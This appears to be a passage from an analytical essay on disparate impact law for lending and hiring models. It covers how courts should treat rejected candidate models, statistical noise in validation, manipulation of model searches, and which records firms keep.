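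Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of the estimate's uncertainty, so the method can't yet guarantee that a better model exists for new applicants. They suggest that if a court won't accept the estimate as proof, a plaintiff could use it to support a request for access to the lender's data and model.

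## What a rejected model proves in hindsight

A court with access to the lender's records could run all 99 rejected models on the people who have applied since the lender made its choice. It would probably find one with less disparity than the model the lender used. A rejected applicant could then argue that the lender had a less discriminatory model and chose not to use it.

In the experiment by Laufer and colleagues, every simulated firm followed the same sensible rule of choosing the model with the lowest validation score among 100 candidates. On Adult, at least one rejected model had less disparity on the test data than the chosen model in 27% to 70% of searches, depending on the type of model and how the firm varied it. On German Credit, the figure was over 98%. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish firms for having considered and rejected such models, because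 firms searching in good faith will often do the same.

### The proposal they were answering

They attribute the idea of punishing these rejections to *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (2019), an article on hiring algorithms by Scherer, King and Mrkonich of the employment law firm Littler Mendelson. But the article's purpose was to narrow employers' liability. Training a neural network usually produces a model that small adjustments can't improve, but that may be far from the best possible. Training from a different starting point produces a different model, so an employer always risks a plaintiff finding a better one later. Scherer and colleagues think a court could reasonably order the employer to use the better model from then on, but that awarding relief for the past would be punitive, because the employer hadn't known about that model.

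Under their proposal, a plaintiff challenging an otherwise valid hiring model would have to show that the employer considered and rejected another modelling method. The plaintiff would also have to show that this method would have served the employer's legitimate interests, reasonably improved the selection rate for the plaintiff's group, and not unreasonably reduced the employer's ability to pick the best candidates. The central question is whether the rejection was "objectively unreasonable".

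On that standard, the two positions are fairly close. A lender that rejects model B because model C has a lower validation score has acted reasonably, even if B later turns out better. However, the proposal doesn't specify which data a court should use to decide whether B was an improvement. If the court used later data, one of the many models rejected in any large search could look better by chance. It is also unclear whether a retrained copy of the same model counts as another "modeling methodology". The phrase fits a choice between logistic regression and a neural network better than a choice among 100 random seeds.

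A more serious problem is that an employer or lender that trains only one model has no rejected model that could be used against it. For the lender with 2,000 people per group and a spread of 1.3 points, searching among 100 candidates lowers the true disparity by 2.9 points on average, but leaves a 56% chance that some rejected model was truly better. If the lender trains only one model, it avoids that legal risk, but its applicants face a true disparity that is 2.9 points higher on average.

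Employers have responded to this kind of incentive before. Scherer and colleagues cite the legal writer Lex Larson's observation that after *Griggs*, many employers gave up formal tests and went back to subjective judgment because they feared the tests would make them liable. Subjective decisions also leave fewer records.

### How little the finding says about the choice

Suppose a court wants to know whether the lender chose the model with the lowest validation score, as it says, or ignored the scores and picked at random. The table compares two findings the court might make from data on later applicants. It uses the signal-and-noise model with 100 candidates and as many people in the later data as in the validation set.

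| Finding on later applicants | Lowest score chosen, 2,000 people per group | Lowest score chosen, 220 per group | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some rejected model has less disparity than the selected one | 71% | 96% | 99% |
| The selected model has more disparity than the average candidate | under 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first finding is weak evidence because it is likely under either explanation. If the court initially thought the two equally probable, this finding would raise the probability of a random pick from 50% to only 58% with 2,000 people per group, and 51% with 220. The second finding would raise it to at least 98% with 2,000 people per group, and 68% with 220. A court should therefore ask how the selected model compares with the whole pool, and give little weight to the fact that one of the 99 did better.

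Collecting more data after deployment wouldn't change this much, because even exact measurements would reveal a better rejected model after most honest searches.

Picking the best of the rejected models in hindsight also creates a new winner's curse. With 2,000 people per group, about five of the 99 rejected models will show less disparity than the selected model on the later data, although only about two truly have less. If the two data sets are equally large, the model with the lowest disparity on the later data has, on average, the same true disparity as the lender's choice. Yet its measured disparity on the later data will be about 0.8 points lower on average.

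### Two models that looked the same

Laufer and colleagues make the argument with two models, h₁ and h₂. On the firm's data, the two have roughly the same projected performance, so the firm picks h₁ arbitrarily. After deployment, a plaintiff adds the data on actual applicants, and h₂ now appears less discriminatory. If h₂ legally counts as a less discriminatory alternative, the firm is liable for failing to make a distinction it could not have made. They compare the plaintiff's tactic to d-hacking, because the plaintiff chooses between near-identical models after seeing which one appears less discriminatory.

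If the firm chooses between two truly equal models, there is a 50% chance that the rejected one will look better on later data. With 100 such models, the chance that at least one rejected model will look better rises to 99%. The best of the 99 rejected models will look about 1.8 points better than the selected one on average, if the later data include 2,000 people per group and any two models disagree on 10% of them.

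This is why, under their definition, an alternative counts as a less discriminatory algorithm only if it is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have significantly less disparity. A plaintiff can almost always construct a model that beats the original on existing data, and a court normally has no held-out data to test it on. Suppose a firm uses logistic regression because it has too little data to train anything more complicated, and the plaintiff produces a complex neural network that does better on every available measure. The court would still have to judge whether the network would do better on new people, and Laufer and colleagues think no formula can replace that judgment. When both models come from the same class, such as two logistic regressions, they think a court can reasonably compare measured results because it has no other evidence.

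The lack of held-out data is less of a problem for a model that the firm rejected before deployment, because nobody could have fitted it to people who hadn't applied yet. Later applicants are a fair test of such a model if the plaintiff names it in advance, but not if the plaintiff tries all 99 rejected models on them and presents the one that scores best.

Which data to use depends on the purpose. To decide whether a firm discriminated in the past, or to encourage firms to search before deployment, Laufer and colleagues would rely on the data available before deployment. A firm can act on that standard because it can run the same comparison itself. To decide which model the firm should use in future, they would use all the available data, including data on recent applicants. They acknowledge a tension between the two approaches and leave it to the courts.

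One objection is that disparate impact law isn't mainly about blame. In a passage from *Griggs* quoted by Scherer and colleagues, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". People denied loans under h₁ are equally badly off whether or not the lender could have known. But the federal employment statute makes an employer liable at this stage if it "refuses to adopt" the alternative, and an employer can hardly refuse an alternative that nobody can yet identify. Using later data to choose the firm's next model, but not to decide whether it is liable for past decisions, protects future applicants and leaves past ones without compensation.

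### Which model to use from now on

Later data are useful even when they don't establish fault. In the two-model case, Laufer and colleagues note that h₂'s advantage on the new data might be due to chance, but that without further information h₂ is still more likely than not to have less disparity than the other model in future.

The same is true of a larger pool of models. If the lender has 2,000 people per group in its validation set and gets another 2,000 per group after deployment, it can rank all 100 candidates on the combined data and switch to the top-ranked one. This lowers the lender's true disparity by a further 0.2 points on average. With 220 people per group in each set, the average improvement is 0.4 points. These gains are small, but the lender doesn't have to train any new models to get them.

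Accuracy is harder to check, because the rejected model, h₂, would have approved some applicants the lender turned down, and the lender will never learn whether they would have repaid. So the later data may show that h₂ has less disparity without showing that it would have been acceptable for the business.

### When the gap is too large for chance

Some gaps are too large to be noise. With 2,000 later applicants per group and two models that disagree on 10% of them, the gap between the models has a standard error of 1 point. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, a court should require a gap of at least 1.6 points for one rejected model named in advance, and about 3.3 points for the best of 99 rejected models. With 220 applicants per group, those thresholds are 5 and 10 points.

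A plaintiff can avoid the higher threshold by waiting. If one rejected model stands out among this quarter's applicants, the plaintiff can name it and test only that model on next quarter's applicants. An advantage that came from luck will tend to disappear. If the named model and the deployed one are equal, the named model has a 6% chance of coming out ahead in all of the next four quarters.

Even a large and stable gap doesn't prove that the lender chose badly, because the applicants may have changed since the lender made its choice. The court must also check whether the gap was visible in the validation data. A plaintiff can use later applicants to argue that those data were unrepresentative from the start. Laufer and colleagues treat that argument as a separate challenge.

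The case is different if the gap was visible when the company chose its model. Black and colleagues describe a company that finds a less discriminatory model during development and decides not to adopt it. That model might be evidence that the company knew it could meet its business needs with less disparate impact and refused to. Under their proposal, the company would then have to show why it needed the more discriminatory model. This is consistent with the warning from Laufer and colleagues, because their simulated firms rejected models that looked worse at the time.

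### Hiding a bad choice in a noisy search

If courts excuse every wrong selection as bad luck, a firm can manipulate validation to get the model it wants. Suppose a lender prefers a model that is more profitable but has 2 points more disparity than its rival. On a validation set with 220 people per group, the preferred model has a 25% chance of showing less disparity than the rival. If the lender draws five separate validation sets of that size and keeps the one most favorable to its preferred model, the chance rises to 76%. The lender could then present that model as the winner of a fair search, and blame noise if the rival later proves less discriminatory. With 2,000 people per group in each of the five sets, the chance would be only 11%.

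A firm can also set the accuracy threshold after seeing the results, just high enough to exclude the models with the least disparity, or add further conditions such as a maximum false positive rate. Black and colleagues point out that every extra condition reduces the number of models that count as equally good. They want courts to make firms justify their definition of performance instead of deferring to it.

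Scherer and colleagues would also hold some firms responsible. An employer would face a claim of intentional discrimination if it manipulated the starting conditions of training, or avoided a reasonable search, in order to discriminate. But intent is difficult to prove, and a firm that only wanted a more profitable model might not have intended to discriminate.

### The records that separate the cases

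A court can distinguish an honest miss from a poor or manipulated search if the firm kept the right records.

| Record | Consistent with an honest miss | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate trained, with its date, settings and random seed | The list is complete, and the candidates differ in meaningful ways | Gaps in the list, or a pool padded with near-copies |
| Every candidate's validation scores for disparity and accuracy | The selected model had the lowest disparity among those accurate enough | A rejected model was equally accurate and clearly less discriminatory |
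| The selection rule, and when the firm adopted it | The firm wrote the rule down before it saw any scores | The threshold changed after scoring and excluded the leading candidates |
| The number of people from each group in the validation set, and how the firm chose them | The firm used most of the suitable data it had | A small sample from a large file, or several samples with only one reported |
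| The selected model's result on a test set | One test, reported whatever the result | Repeated tests, or no test |

No single row is conclusive. For example, a firm may change its accuracy threshold because it discovers an error in its data. Black and colleagues recommend that firms document why they did not pursue other paths. A court could then check such an explanation against what the firm wrote at the time.

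The most useful record to keep is each candidate model's decision about each person in the validation set, together with that person's group. An expert could then recalculate every disparity, see how often the models disagreed, and work out how much of the ranking was noise. For 100 models and 4,000 people, that is 400,000 yes-or-no decisions, which take up about 50 kilobytes. The firm should also keep the models themselves, so that an expert can run them on later applicants.

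The sequence of scores also shows how hard the firm searched. Hays and colleagues note that a regulator might fault a firm that trained a million models when a hundred would have done nearly as well, because it could have put that effort into other parts of development. It is riskier to infer from an early stop how little a firm cared about disparity. Suppose a lender stops after ten models, with a lowest score of 5 points, when another model would cost $50. If it was following Hays and colleagues' stopping rule, it valued a one-point reduction at no more than about $23. But the rule greatly overstates the improvement the next model is likely to bring. Under the signal-and-noise model with 2,000 people per group, stopping there would make sense for a lender that valued a point at up to about $900.

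Missing records hurt whichever side has the burden of proof. Under the test that Scherer and colleagues propose, the plaintiff must show that the employer considered and rejected an alternative, so an employer that kept no records is safer. Black and colleagues would instead require the firm to show that it made a reasonable search, which would be hard to do without records.
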